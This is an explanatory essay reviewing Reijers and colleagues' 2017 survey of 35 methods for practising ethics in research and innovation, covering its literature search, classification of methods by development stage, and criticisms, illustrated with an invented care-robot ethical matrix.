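# The review of methods for practising ethics in research and innovation by Wessel Reijers and colleagues

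## What did the review set out to do, and how were its sources found?

*Methods for Practising Ethics in Research and Innovation* (2017) reviews procedures that ethicists, engineers and policy makers can follow when a new technology raises ethical questions. Wessel Reijers wrote it with David Wright, Philip Brey, Karsten Weber, Rowena Rodrigues, Declan O'Sullivan and Bert Gordijn. The journal *Science and Engineering Ethics* published it online on 12 September 2017 and in print in October 2018. The authors gathered 136 sources and found 35 methods in them. They sorted the methods by stage of development, criticised them and recommended improvements.

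Scholars began to propose methods for practising ethics in research and innovation in the 1990s, mostly within single fields such as computing or medicine. Their concerns went well beyond product safety. A care robot may reduce a patient's autonomy, for instance, and a technology that prolongs life raises questions of fairness for society as a whole. By 2015 there were many proposals, but according to Reijers and colleagues, nobody had yet attempted a comprehensive overview.

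Reijers was then a doctoral student at Dublin City University, supervised by Gordijn and O'Sullivan. Brey is a philosopher at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, Weber worked at a technology assessment institute in Regensburg, and Wright and Rodrigues worked at Trilateral Research and Consulting in London. Two of the seven were partly reviewing their own work, because the 35 methods include ones they had developed. Wright had developed a version of ethical impact assessment (EIA), a managed procedure for finding, judging and reducing a project's ethical impacts. Brey had developed anticipatory technology ethics (ATE), which deals with technologies that have no concrete design yet.

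The main support came from the ADAPT Centre, an Irish research centre for digital content technology that draws on Irish and European regional funds. According to the acknowledgements, the research was also "partly conducted" within SATORI (Stakeholders Acting Together On the ethical impact assessment of Research and Innovation), an EU project that aimed to create a common European framework for ethics assessment. SATORI ran from January 2014 to the end of September 2017 and had 17 partners from 13 European countries, according to *Periodic Report Summary 3*, its closing summary on CORDIS, the EU's database of funded research. Its coordinator is listed on CORDIS as based in Enschede, where Brey's university is. In the acknowledgements of his dissertation, *Practising Narrative Virtue Ethics of Technology in Research and Innovation* (2019), Reijers thanks Brey for bringing him into SATORI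 and supporting his research on methods. The article is connected to SATORI but is not an official result of the project. The authors speak only for themselves, and SATORI published its framework separately.

### What counts as a method

"Practising ethics" is a deliberately broad term. It covers a code of conduct for a single project, a checklist of ethical issues, an ethicist who joins a design team, and researchers who discuss ethical problems with stakeholders. Reijers and colleagues define a stakeholder as a person or group that affects an ethical impact, is affected by it, or has an interest in the project.

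The authors define a method more narrowly, borrowing a phrase from the philosopher Thomas Nickles, for whom methods are "detailed, content-specific […] problem solving procedures". In practice, they look for stated steps. In the dissertation, Reijers gives the simple example of gathering the relevant facts, describing a technology's possible consequences for different stakeholders, and then evaluating those consequences. A method in this sense concerns how people should find and judge ethical issues, and need not specify which values they should hold.

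Research and innovation is the process that runs from scientific knowledge, through design and testing, to a product in use. Reijers and colleagues distinguish its ethics from conventional research ethics, which deals with the professional conduct of researchers, such as their scientific integrity and treatment of human subjects. In a trial of a care robot, for example, research ethics covers whether patients gave informed consent. The review is about questions such as whether these robots leave patients with less control over their own care once hospitals buy them. This is only part of what the SATORI project covered, since the project also included research ethics, such as animal experiments and scientific integrity.

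Technology assessment, a neighbouring field, studies the likely effects of a technology on society, usually to inform decisions. Health technology assessment is its medical branch. Another neighbouring field, responsible research and innovation (RRI), is a European policy and research approach that involves society in steering research and its results. MoRRI's *Analytical report on the dimension of research and innovation ethics* (2020), from an EU project that monitored RRI, treats ethics as one of RRI's six dimensions, beside public engagement, science literacy, gender equality, open access and governance. RRI followed earlier programmes on the "ethical, legal and social aspects" (ELSA) or "implications" (ELSI) of science. From all this literature, Reijers and colleagues took only work that deals explicitly and mainly with ethics, and left out most writing on governance and policy advice.

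### From 2,626 hits to 136 sources

Reijers and colleagues searched Web of Knowledge, Scopus and SpringerLink. The phrases closest to their topic, such as "practising ethics", turned up little of value, so they relied on "assessment", the usual name for this activity in applied ethics. They added three queries to reach the ELSA, ELSI and RRI literature. The ten queries gave the following results, added up over the three databases.

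| Query | Hits | Useful results |
|---|---|---|
| "Ethical assessment" | 875 | 26 |
| "Ethics assessment" | 158 | 3 |
| "Ethical impact assessment" | 33 | 16 |
| "Ethical technology assessment" | 45 | 8 |
| "Ethics methodology" | 128 | 13 |
| "Practising ethics" | 189 | 2 |
| "Incorporating ethics" and "research" | 300 | 8 |
| "Research and innovation" and "method" | 228 | 16 |
| "ELSA", "research", "innovation" and "method" | 263 | 8 |
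| "ELSI", "research", "innovation" and "method" | 402 | 7 |

The hits in these rows add up to 2,621, but the authors report 2,626. The difference comes from the Scopus column of their table, where the entries add up to 779 but the printed total is 784. This doesn't affect the later steps of the review. Three of the searches at first returned too many results to read, so the authors narrowed them. In Scopus, for example, "ethics methodology" returned 3,781 results, and requiring the exact phrase reduced them to 15.

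Reijers and colleagues then screened titles and abstracts by hand. They kept sources that concerned ethics, did so in the context of research and innovation, and clearly mentioned or discussed methods or approaches for practising ethics in that context. They excluded work on science education, clinical practice or the ethics of management. This left 107 results, or 73 after removing duplicates.

The last step was backwards snowballing, which means checking the reference lists of the sources already found. A reference qualified if its title contained "ethics" or a related word together with "research", "innovation" or "technology", or if the title named a method the authors had already found. Snowballing added 63 sources, for a total of 136. The authors could not obtain three others that would have qualified.

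Reijers and colleagues ran their searches in October 2015, except for the query on "research and innovation" and "method", which they ran in 2017. From that query they kept only sources from before November 2015, so that the whole sample would have the same cut-off. The review appeared in late 2017 and therefore describes the field as it stood two years earlier.

### Health technology and computing

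Of the 136 sources, 93 deal with a particular field and 43 are general. Health technologies form the largest group, with 24 sources. Information systems and computer science have 13 each, nanotechnology and agricultural and environmental research 9 each, and the engineering sciences 8. The ranking depends somewhat on how the fields are grouped. Information systems and computer science together have 26 sources, more than health technologies, but adding the 7 sources on healthcare and biomedicine to health technologies would bring that group to 31.

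Writers on health technology assessment mostly argued that ethics should play a larger part in it, or complained that clear guidance was missing. Richard Ashcroft doubted that the field could deal with ethics at all, given its focus on technical questions. The many methods proposed included checklists, a "rapid ethical assessment" and a revised "Socratic approach" built on questions, but the review found no sign that the field had broadly adopted any of them. In computing, by contrast, the same named methods recur in papers by different people. One is value sensitive design (VSD), which builds human values into a design through conceptual, empirical and technical study. Another is ETHICS (an acronym), a method for designing information systems.

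Horton, Calleja and colleagues (2024) report in *Ethical analysis*, a guide for people who search the literature for health technology assessments, that there is still no widely accepted standard method for ethical analysis and that most assessments don't include any. They also describe a dispute over whether anyone can review ethical questions systematically.

This is compatible with SATORI's own finding that ethics assessment strongly governs only the medical sciences. *Great difference in ethics assessment of scientific disciplines*, a short CORDIS notice on the project's comparative study, reports that finding and partly explains it by the history of harmful experiments on humans and animals. That is the history of research ethics, and medicine can have strict rules for its experiments but still lack an agreed way to judge what a new device will do to patients and hospitals.

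However, the evidence on the computing side is weaker than it looks. A method that several authors discuss is established among academics, but companies and laboratories may not use it.

### How good is the sample?

The review is fairly open about its procedure for its genre. *Current state of ethics literature synthesis*, a systematic review of reviews, found that 93% of the reviews it examined named their databases and 81% stated inclusion or exclusion criteria, but only 27% gave the date or period of the search and 35% the selection procedure. Reijers and his co-authors report all four. They do not say who screened the 2,626 hits or whether a second person checked the choices, which matters because they kept only about one hit in 25.

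The search method limited which sources the review could find. Reijers and colleagues included only work in English and acknowledge that they probably missed interesting sources in other languages. More than half of the useful results, 58 of 107, came from SpringerLink, the platform of a single publisher. They searched no specialised ethics database, which could matter most for the medical sources. Horton and colleagues cite a comparison in which relevant results from MEDLINE, the main medical database, and the German ethics database BELIT overlapped by only 3 to 4%.

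A subtler problem is that Reijers and colleagues were partly searching for methods they already knew. Nearly half of the sample (63 of 136) came from reference lists, and one of the two rules for adding a reference was that its title named a method found earlier. The notes to the article list 13 such names, including VSD, ETHICS and the ethical matrix (a table of ethical principles against stakeholders). A source on a known method could thus be added just because its title named the method, while a source on an unknown method needed the right words in its title. Two of the ten queries had a similar effect because "ethical impact assessment" and "ethical technology assessment" are also the names of particular methods. These two queries produced 24 of the 107 useful results. The number of sources on a method is therefore a poor measure of its importance.

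The contrast between health and computing probably holds despite this objection. Two methods from health technology assessment (the Swedish assessment council's approach and interactive technology assessment) each had only one source, even though they were also on the list of 13 names.

An earlier stage of the review gives some idea of how much the sample depends on the search terms. In March 2017 Reijers gave a talk on his doctoral work, *Practising Narrative Virtue Ethics Of Technology In Research and Innovation* (2017). His slides list seven queries, 1,728 hits and 101 sources, 50 from the databases and 51 from reference lists. The first seven rows of the table above also add up to 1,728 hits, so the last three queries, aimed at ELSA, ELSI and RRI, raised the total from 101 sources to 136, an increase of about a third. They raised the number of unique database sources from 50 to 73, so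 the first search was not close to complete, and further queries in the same direction would probably have found more.

Reijers concedes much of this in his dissertation, which reprints the review as a chapter and adds a discussion of its limits. He writes that most ethicists of technology do not engage thoroughly with the writing on RRI, and that most RRI scholars do not engage with the ethics of technology. Because the review starts from the ethics side, he expects its sample to favour that side and to miss useful ideas from the RRI literature.

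Reijers also accepts that the review works with a narrow idea of innovation, drawing on a criticism of the RRI literature by Vincent Blok and Pieter Lemmens. They argue that writers on responsible innovation assume that innovation means technology, that its purpose is economic, and that it is good in principle. Ethics is then left to deal with the side effects of a process that nobody questions. Blok and Lemmens object that innovation can also be a new way of organising work, that it can serve public rather than commercial ends, and that some of its harms result from its success, as when driverless lorries put drivers out of work. Reijers takes up the points about purpose and harm when he develops his own method later in the dissertation, but he keeps the focus on technology.

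In his final chapter, he acknowledges that restricting the review to methods explicitly about ethics excluded technology assessment and environmental impact assessment, which often deal with ethical issues under another name. Methods in those fields go back to the 1970s, and governments and research projects have used them far more often than the methods reviewed. He adds that business and management researchers know more about how stakeholder participation works in practice. Work that the search was designed to exclude might therefore already have offered remedies for some of the shortcomings the review finds in its 35 methods.

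## What methods did the review find, and how do they work?

Reijers and colleagues sort the 35 methods by when in a project people would use them. They divide research and innovation into three stages: coming up with an idea for a technology, designing and testing it, and producing it and introducing it to society.

The review groups the methods by stage. Ex ante methods are for technologies that have no concrete design yet, intra methods are for technologies being designed and tested, and ex post methods are for technologies that already exist. Each category has four sub-aims. The table below follows the version in Reijers's dissertation, with the number of sources for each method in brackets.

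| Category | Sub-aim | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante (8 methods, 16 sources) | Identify emerging technologies | ETICA (2) |
| | Understand their ethical impacts | Scenario approaches (4) |
| | Evaluate them ethically | ATE (2), ethical technology assessment (1), impact and acceptability analysis (1), ethics of uncertainty (1) |
| | Assess claims about their impacts | Discourse ethics (4), NEST-ethics (1) |
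| Intra (14 methods, 31 sources) | Bring ethicists into projects | Ethical parallel research (1), embedded researcher (1), walkshop approach (1) |
| | Disclose ethical issues in a design | Disclosive ethics (2) |
| | Embed values in a design | VSD (9), human-driven design (2), interactive technology assessment (1), value analysis (1), technological mediation approach (1), pro-ethical design (1), triangular model (1) |
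| | Organise the practice of ethics | ETHICS (6), EIA (3), rapid ethical assessment (1) |
| Ex post (13 methods, 27 sources) | Identify ethical impacts | Checklists (5), Swedish assessment council's approach (1), survival ethics (1) |
| | Evaluate ethical impacts | Ethical matrix (10), network approach (2), eclectic approach (1), human practices approach (1) |
| | Organise the governance of ethical analysis | Socially responsible modelling (1), revised Socratic approach (1), ethic-innovation model (1), just war theory (1) |
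| | Support ethical decisions with technology | Metric of evil (1), ethical algorithm (1) |

Twenty-three of the 35 methods have a single source, often the article in which the inventors proposed the method. The ethical matrix, VSD and ETHICS together account for 25 of the 74 entries. At least 62 of the 136 sources do not count towards any method. Many of those argue that a field needs more ethics, set out criteria for a good method, or compare and criticise existing methods.

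The counts are also approximate. Reijers and colleagues cite four publications on ETICA, a European project on emerging information technology, in their text, but they count only two in their table. They describe the numbers as sources "using" a method, so they may have left out sources that only discuss it.

The review explains the steps of twelve methods, one for each sub-aim. ETHICS is not one of them, although only two methods have more sources.

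### Before there is a design

Ex ante methods are a response to uncertainty. Sources on five of the eight methods refer to the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's development, people know too little about its harms to steer it well. Later they know more, but by then society is used to the technology and it is hard to change. Another difficulty is that moral views may change with the technology. For example, people who live in a society full of personal data may come to care less about privacy.

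The intended users are mostly ethicists and specialists in RRI or foresight, the systematic study of possible futures. Exceptions include ethical technology assessment, which Elin Palm and Sven Ove Hansson designed for use with technology developers. But the review found that writers on ex ante methods seldom explain how to involve stakeholders.

Researchers on the ETICA (Ethical Issues of Emerging ICT Applications) project began by reading what governments, research institutes and companies expected of future information technologies. They condensed this material into "meta-vignettes", short profiles of each technology's defining features, likely applications and ethical issues. They also ran a bibliometric analysis, a statistical study of academic publications, to find which ethical concepts scholars connected with each technology.

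*Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies* (Brey, 2012) describes the next steps. The researchers entered the issues in a matrix of technologies and their applications. Robots, for instance, raise different questions as household servants, companions and soldiers, but all of them carry sensors, which raise some of the same questions, such as privacy. The researchers then evaluated and ranked the issues and made recommendations to policy makers.

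Scenario approaches are a family of methods for working out stories about the future. The review's example is the techno-ethical scenarios of Marianne Boenink, Tsjalling Swierstra and Dirk Stemerding, which have three steps:

1. Describe the "moral landscape", meaning the present beliefs, practices and rules that bear on the technology.
2. Introduce the technology and work out which controversies it could cause.
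3. Judge which resolution of each controversy is most plausible, and describe the moral landscape that results.

The second step uses NEST-ethics, a catalogue of arguments from past disputes about technology. NEST stands for "new and emerging science and technology". An analyst lists the promises people make for the technology, then the likely objections (that it will not work, that it violates rights, that its benefits will go to the wrong people), and then the replies. Brey reports that Boenink and colleagues tried the approach on molecular medicine. Their scenario follows medical experiments on humans in the Netherlands from 2010 to 2030 and projects several changes in what people consider acceptable.

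Brey's own method, ATE, is for evaluation. Brey (2012), in *Anticipating Ethical Issues in Emerging IT*, divides the analysis into three levels:

- The technology level concerns a collection of related techniques, whatever people later build with them. Genetic engineering always involves changing DNA, so anyone who objects to that in principle objects at this level.
- The artefact level concerns types of device and procedure. Nuclear technology has produced reactors and bombs, but also smoke detectors, and each type raises its own issues.
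- The application level concerns particular uses. Morphine is a painkiller, and its use for mercy killing is a separate moral question.

For evidence about the technology itself, Brey recommends that ethicists ask engineers. At the levels of artefacts and applications, he recommends that they use existing forecasts, surveys of experts and roundtable discussions, and carry out their own studies of the future if these are not enough.

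The ethical analysis then has two stages. In the identification stage, analysts compare the forecasts with a checklist of values under four headings: harms and risks, rights, justice, and well-being and the common good. To do this, they must define each value in terms of real conditions. For example, Brey defines information privacy as the right to control access to one's personal information, so the analyst can ask whether a planned system is likely to give people that control. Because any checklist is incomplete, Brey also advises a search of the ethics literature and an analysis that starts from the intuitions of stakeholders or of the analyst. In the evaluation stage, analysts weigh how important and how likely each issue is. They may add a third stage with recommendations for design or policy.

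Discourse ethics comes from the philosophers Jürgen Habermas and Karl-Otto Apel. According to the review, William Rehg was the first to apply it to research and innovation in information technology. Under its two principles, a norm can be valid only if everyone it affects could approve it in a practical discussion, and the consequences of following the norm, including unforeseen ones, should be acceptable to all stakeholders.

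This gives participants a procedure for testing arguments about an emerging technology. Suppose someone says that hospitals should buy care robots because the robots will let patients live independently. Participants first separate the forecast about what the robots will do from the judgement that independence is worth the investment. They check the forecast against empirical evidence and general indicators about the future. Then they ask whether the stakeholders can accept the position that depends on the forecast.

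### During design and testing

Intra methods aim to enable, organise and ensure ethical design. Reijers and colleagues name three groups of users. Ethicists use these methods to find issues and take part in projects, policy makers to organise the work, and researchers and designers to deal with ethics as they develop the technology.

In ethical parallel research, an ethicist works alongside a project team. Anke van Gorp and a colleague used it in a European project on how safe people feel, which was developing a way for local governments to measure security. The procedure has five steps:

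1. Gather information about the project.
2. Reflect on the ethical issues and search for relevant literature.
3. Prepare a discussion with the team about the issues and possible remedies.
4. Hold the discussion and take decisions.
5. Report the issues and the decisions.

In the security project, the team was able to address several issues through the design of its survey.

Disclosive ethics, also from Brey, is meant for moral issues that nobody is debating yet because the technology is too complex or opaque for outsiders to notice them. An analyst examines a technology in light of one value, such as privacy, then uses moral theory to write guidelines for designers. Herman Tavani describes three levels of work: disclosing the issues, developing the theory, and applying the theory to the issues. The first level requires researchers' knowledge of the system and the second requires ethicists'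 knowledge, so the two groups have to work together.

Value sensitive design (VSD) combines three investigations. In the conceptual investigation, the team identifies the stakeholders and drafts working definitions of the values at stake. In the empirical investigation, it uses interviews, surveys and other social science methods to find out how stakeholders regard those values when they use the technology. In the technical investigation, it studies how properties of the technology support or hinder the values. For a care robot, a team might define autonomy as a patient's control over daily routines, ask patients and nurses which routines matter most, and examine whether the robot's fixed schedule takes that control away.

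EIA is mainly a way of managing the work. Reijers and colleagues list 15 steps in four phases, taken from a 2013 article by Wright and Michael Friedewald.

| Phase | Steps |
|---|---|
| Preparation | (1) Decide whether an assessment is necessary; (2) choose the assessors and set their terms of reference; (3) write a plan; (4) describe what they will assess; (5) identify stakeholders |
| Assessment | (6) Analyse the ethical impacts; (7) consult stakeholders; (8) check compliance with regulations; (9) identify risks and possible solutions |
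| Reporting and action | (10) Make recommendations; (11) publish a report; (12) carry out the recommendations |
| Follow-up | (13) Arrange a review and audit, possibly by a third party; (14) update the assessment if the project changes; (15) promote ethical awareness throughout the organisation |

The list does not specify how the assessors should find the impacts in step 6. *A framework for the ethical impact assessment of information technology* (Wright, 2010) proposes sets of questions under four principles from medical ethics (respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice), with a separate section on privacy and data protection. The organisation sends stakeholders a briefing paper that says who will benefit from the technology and who may bear its consequences. A neutral facilitator leads the discussion and seeks consensus but records dissenting views in the final report.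 The organisation usually keeps the final decision.

One of Wright's examples is Google Buzz, a social network launched in February 2010. Google created networks for Gmail users from the people they emailed, without asking them first. Email contacts can reveal a person's doctor or a journalist's source. Google was heavily criticised and changed the service within days. Wright suggests that an assessment before the launch might have prevented the problem. This is plausible, since users would probably have noticed the faulty default setting if they had been consulted, but the argument relies on hindsight and does not test the method.

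### Once the technology exists

Ex post methods are used to identify, analyse and resolve the ethical impacts of existing technologies. Most are for experts, such as ethicists, government agencies or professionals in a particular field, but some are open to any stakeholder.

The simplest methods are checklists, which Reijers and colleagues describe as widely used in practice. Some list broad goods such as "flourishing" and "freedom", some list ethical issues such as safety and sustainability, and others list questions, such as whether any component of the technology raises a moral problem. Reijers and colleagues treat all these checklists as one method because they share a structure and a purpose.

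With the ethical matrix, assessors also consider who a technology affects. Ben Mepham presented the matrix as a framework for judging novel foods. It is a table in which each cell pairs one principle with one stakeholder, and assessors reason about whether the technology promotes or infringes that principle for that stakeholder. For a genetically modified fish, the cell for consumers and autonomy could cover whether shoppers can tell it from ordinary fish, and the cell for fish farmers and justice could cover whether small farms can afford the new breed. The completed table shows the benefits and burdens for each stakeholder. Other researchers have used the matrix on carbon capture and storage, the killing of day-old chicks and horse welfare.

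The ethic-innovation model is for companies and deals partly with compliance. It has four stages:

1. Determine the time horizon of the people who take the decisions.
2. Determine how sensitive they are to ethical questions.
3. Build ethics into the company's values, goals, strategy and business models.
4. Describe the innovation decisions that take ethical values into account.

The "metric of evil", proposed for military decisions, is the only one of the twelve explained methods designed to produce a calculation. Its designers, Reed and Jones, want an equation that estimates how much evil an action could cause. They identify the possible consequences of actions and choose parameters that represent a basic moral system. Experts help set the parameters' values, and the designers adjust the weights step by step. Reijers and colleagues expect interest in such methods to grow because machines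 such as self-driving cars need this kind of decision procedure. However, people who disagree about morality can still disagree about which experts and weights to choose, so the equation doesn't resolve their disagreement.

### Do the categories hold up?

Reijers and colleagues call the three categories a "useful heuristic" and accept that some methods fit imperfectly. They give the example of discourse ethics, which people can also use on existing technologies. They add that Rehg's version might be an ex post method, which would explain why it involves a wider range of stakeholders than most ex ante methods.

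The terms can cause confusion because the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven used "ex ante" differently in 2008, when he divided methods in computer ethics into "ex ante" and "ex post". His "ex ante" methods focus on design, so VSD is ex ante in his scheme and intra in the review. Reijers and colleagues added "intra" to separate cases where a team is designing a technology it already has a general idea of from cases where the systems and applications are ones somebody might design some day. The distinction matters because a design team can show users a prototype, while an ethicist studying an undesigned technology has only forecasts.

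Several methods cross that line, though, including Brey's. Brey uses a different model, in which research and development is followed by three stages from the philosopher James Moor: introduction, permeation and power. Devices are few and costly at introduction, become standard and cheaper during permeation, and are everywhere by the power stage. Brey counts a technology as emerging until the end of the introduction stage. His method, ATE, therefore covers the design of devices and their first use, which the review assigns to intra and ex post methods.

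Ethical technology assessment fits the ex ante label poorly because it is closer to parallel research than to writing scenarios. Nielsen, Gurzawska and Brey (2015), in *Ethical Impact Assessment and Conventional Impact Assessment*, a background paper for SATORI, describe it as a way for ethicists to take part in a development project throughout its life-cycle. Palm and Hansson reject "crystal ball ambitions" and want ethicists to work from what is already known about the technology.

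The evidence for classifying EIA as an intra method is mixed. Wright wants organisations to begin it as early in development as possible, and offers it for policies and services as well as technologies. But Brey considers it better suited to concrete projects that already have design specifications, which supports the classification.

The ex post category, which is meant for methods that examine finished technologies, also has problems. Matthias Kaiser and colleagues applied the ethical matrix to genetically modified fish in 2007, before anyone sold such fish as food. The matrix needs only a reasonably clear description of a product, even one that is still planned. The ethic-innovation model is an odd fit for the category because it is about how a company decides on its innovations. A team choosing a method would do better to consider what information it has (a forecast, a prototype or experience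 of use) than to rely on the label.

The sub-aims overlap as well. ETICA is listed under identifying emerging technologies, although its researchers also evaluated the issues and advised policy makers. Checklists count as an ex post method, but ATE, ethical technology assessment and EIA all include a checklist. NEST-ethics has its own entry even though it is also the second step of techno-ethical scenarios. Several different scenario methods, however, share one entry. The total of 35 therefore depends on how Reijers and colleagues grouped the methods, and another team could have reached a noticeably different number from the same sources.

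## What did the authors find wrong with the methods, and what did they recommend?

Reijers and colleagues criticise the methods in four areas: uncertainty about the future, ethical design, the impacts of existing technologies, and stakeholder participation. The first three correspond to the ex ante, intra and ex post categories, while participation is a problem for all three. In each area they describe two problems and make two recommendations. Most of the criticisms come from other scholars, some in the sample of 136 sources and some in neighbouring fields such as foresight studies. Reijers and colleagues call their list tentative and say it doesn't cover every problem or remedy.

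### Uncertainty about the future

Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, objects when writers on nanotechnology and human enhancement suppose that a technology might one day exist, such as a machine that reads thoughts, and then discuss the threat to privacy as though the machine were on its way. He thinks such foresight is too credulous to take seriously. He also argues that ethical attention is scarce and that imaginary futures draw it away from technologies under development now. He considers some of the questions these writers raise unintelligible, because people cannot imagine themselves as a different kind of being.

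Reijers and colleagues quote this last point as a reason to reject speculation about the future in general, but in Nordmann's article it concerns only plans to remove basic human limits, such as ageing. It does not apply to the question of whether a care robot will leave patients lonely, which can be asked without imagining a new kind of human. His other two objections apply more widely, but they count only against careless forecasts. Nordmann wants ethicists to start from the present and ask how credible a promise is and whether the technology would solve a problem that people already recognise.

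According to the review, *Assessing Expectations* (Lucivero, Swierstra and Boenink, 2011) argues along similar lines. The paper does recommend studying present expectations, and it divides a typical promise into three claims: that the technology will work, that people will use it as intended, and that it will do good. One of its examples is a chip for testing male fertility at home. An ethicist could visit the laboratory to learn how reliable the chip is, then ask gynaecologists and patients whether it would fit their routines. The ethicist would also look for disagreement about the benefits. For instance, some patients might want the freedom to skip further tests at the clinic, while doctors might feel responsible for checking the result.

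However, Lucivero and colleagues disagree with Nordmann on a point that the review omits. They accept that claims about what will work are often too speculative, but argue that claims about what will do good need more speculation, because the people making them assume that moral views will stay the same. The contraceptive pill, for example, weakened one of the main arguments against homosexuality by separating sex from procreation. They therefore want ethicists to use history to imagine how morals might change. Two of the colleagues, Swierstra and Boenink, had also helped to develop techno-ethical scenarios, one of the ex ante methods under criticism, so the article is weak evidence against scenarios.

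The other problem is the assumption that people can learn enough about the future to guide action. Markus and Mentzer, who write on foresight methods, note that unpredictable technical and social changes often upset forecasts. The philosopher Shannon Vallor calls this condition "acute technosocial opacity". According to an account of her argument on the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2017), general moral rules do not avoid it, because a person still has to predict consequences to maximise happiness or to know whether everyone could follow a rule. Vallor therefore recommends cultivating virtues such as honesty, courage and flexibility, so that people can judge well in situations nobody foresaw. Reijers and colleagues also cite Pandza and Ellwood, who describe how virtues help researchers and innovators handle responsibility when uncertainty is high.

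Two recommendations follow:

- Methods that use foresight should discuss the limits of knowledge about the future more thoroughly.
- Where nobody can meaningfully foresee how a technology will develop, methods should use approaches that do not depend on speculation, such as studying present promises or virtue ethics.

The recommendation to discuss limits is well supported, and researchers can follow it without giving up foresight. Grunwald, a philosopher who took part in the debate over Nordmann's criticism, similarly accepts speculation about technology if people make clear how far it counts as knowledge, though he would not call the result applied ethics.

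The recommendation to use other approaches is less convincing. It includes no test for when a future is too uncertain to foresee, and virtue ethics serves a different purpose from a forecast. A funder deciding whether to support a care robot project needs a judgement about that project, which better training for engineers does not supply. *Technology and the Virtues*, a review of Vallor's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, praises her case for virtue but finds that most of the content of the virtues remains undetermined. A writer at Philosophical Disquisitions, who had read only about 65 pages of the book, asks how people can know that their judgement is improving without general standards to measure it against. Reijers concedes in his dissertation that virtue ethics does not solve the problem of unpredictability, but he considers it a promising alternative, to be put into practice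 through schooling and training programmes, for instance.

This part of the article is also somewhat at odds with the views of Brey, one of its co-authors. In 2012 he argued that only methodologically sound forecasting and futures studies could overcome uncertainty. Brey (2017) accepts, though, that the ethics of emerging technologies has only speculative data, and that ethicists who study established technologies can reach better-informed judgements.

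Floridi and Strait (2020), in *Ethical Foresight Analysis*, are more hopeful about foresight. They examined six groups of methods, including ETICA, ethical technology assessment, techno-ethical scenarios and ATE, and found many faults. For example, ETICA's recommendations were too general to act on, and scenarios based on past controversies could miss new kinds of problem. They still concluded that a new kind of ethical foresight was "both feasible and urgently needed". They suggested, among other things, that a company planning a dating app could simulate malicious users before launch.

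Floridi and Strait give little evidence that forecasting is "feasible". They do not compare past forecasts with what later happened, and they admit that most cases may involve too many variables and too little data for reliable simulations. But they focus mainly on companies with a particular product in mind, and they hold that small, local moral changes are easier to forecast than changes in institutions or general principles. A company may well be able to foresee how people will misuse its app next year, even if Vallor is right that nobody can foresee what a whole field of technology will do to society.

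### How a design comes to carry a value

Reijers and colleagues want researchers and designers to deal with ethics in their own work, because engineers usually know far more about a design and its potential than a visiting ethicist does. They complain that existing methods do not explain how to do this. Their evidence is mostly about value sensitive design (VSD). Le Dantec and colleagues found that VSD offers too little guidance on empirical tools, and Borning and Muller wanted it to make the researcher's voice clearer.

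Reijers and colleagues extend this criticism to all the intra methods except, perhaps, ETHICS. That goes further than the evidence, because a shortage of guidance on interviews and surveys does not mean that designers cannot use VSD at all. They consider ETHICS closer to the daily work of people who build information systems, but agree with Bernd Stahl that it lacks an ethical foundation. A team could follow all its steps and still be unable to explain why the resulting design is ethically better.

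The other criticism concerns the idea of building values into a design. Three philosophers of technology find different gaps in it:

- Ibo van de Poel argues that methods do not adequately explain how to turn a value into design requirements. He proposes a "value hierarchy", which links a general value to more specific norms and then to requirements. For a care robot, autonomy could lead to the norm that patients control their own routines, and then to a requirement for a pause button.
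- Noëmi Manders-Huits argues that VSD leaves unclear what values are and what it means to realise them.
- Anders Albrechtslund argues that VSD pays too little attention to the difference between what designers intend and what users do. The early history of the telephone is a good example. Floridi and Strait note that people first expected its main use to be broadcasting music.

Reijers and colleagues suggest that theories of technological mediation could help. According to these theories, technology shapes how people perceive the world and act in it. For example, Aimee van Wynsberghe's work on care robots, which Reijers discusses in his dissertation, includes a robotic system for lifting patients. A nurse who operates it no longer touches the patient during the lift. The designers may have wanted only to make lifting easier, but the machine also changes the relationship between nurse and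 patient. A designer who knows about mediation would look for such effects in advance.

The authors recommend that methods for ethical design should:

- do more to integrate ethics into practitioners' daily work, especially the work of finding ethical issues in a design;
- rest on a normative theory that explains which design choices are ethical, "or how 'ethics' is mediated by technology design".

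The second recommendation uses "or" to join two different tasks. Mediation theory can explain why the lifting machine reduces touch, but a moral theory, such as care ethics, is needed to explain why losing that contact might be bad and whether sparing nurses' backs could justify it. In the dissertation, Reijers chooses an ethical theory and an account of mediation in separate steps. The two recommendations are also hard to satisfy together, since each layer of theory makes a method harder for an engineer to use without an ethicist. The Ethics Canvas, which Reijers later helped develop, is partly a response to the need for a practical tool.

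### Value conflicts and the care robot

Many ex post methods give assessors a list of principles but no way to decide between them when they conflict. Doris Schroeder and Clare Palmer criticise the ethical matrix because it does not help people weigh the problems it uncovers. Matthew Cotton adds that it could provoke conflict among stakeholders. Reijers and colleagues extend the criticism to every method that lists principles without a procedure for resolving conflicts between them.

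The matrix below is an invented example. It uses the principles from Ben Mepham's version (wellbeing, autonomy and justice) and counts safety as part of wellbeing. A hospital has a robot that watches patients at risk of falling. If a patient gets out of bed at night, the robot calls a nurse and blocks the patient's way until the nurse arrives.

| Stakeholder | Wellbeing | Autonomy | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|
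| Patients | Fewer falls | Cannot leave their beds without waiting for a nurse | Frail patients bear nearly all the restrictions |
| Nurses | Fewer emergencies but more alarms | Less freedom to decide who may walk alone | Night staff do most of the extra work |
| Relatives | Less worry | No say in how the robot treats their family member | Those who cannot visit often gain most |

The table shows that the main conflict is within a single row. The same patients gain safety and lose freedom, so the hospital cannot settle the matter by compensating one group for another's gain. The table also shows that the nurses lose discretion, which a discussion about falls could easily miss.

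But the table does not show whether the hospital should let the robot block patients. Counting good and bad cells would not help, because the totals depend on how the assessors divide the stakeholders into groups. A fixed ranking of values would often give a poor answer. If safety always came first, the robot would confine a patient who has a slight risk of falling and fully understands it. Always putting autonomy first would mean letting a badly confused patient walk towards the stairs.

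"Reasoned balancing", as Reijers and colleagues call it, would require more information and an argument. Suppose a trial found that the alarm alone prevented almost as many falls as the alarm and the blocking together. Blocking would then add little safety while greatly restricting patients' freedom, so there would be a good reason to switch it off for patients who understand the risk. The hospital might still keep it for some patients who don't understand it, if it could explain why their situation is different and what evidence would change the decision.

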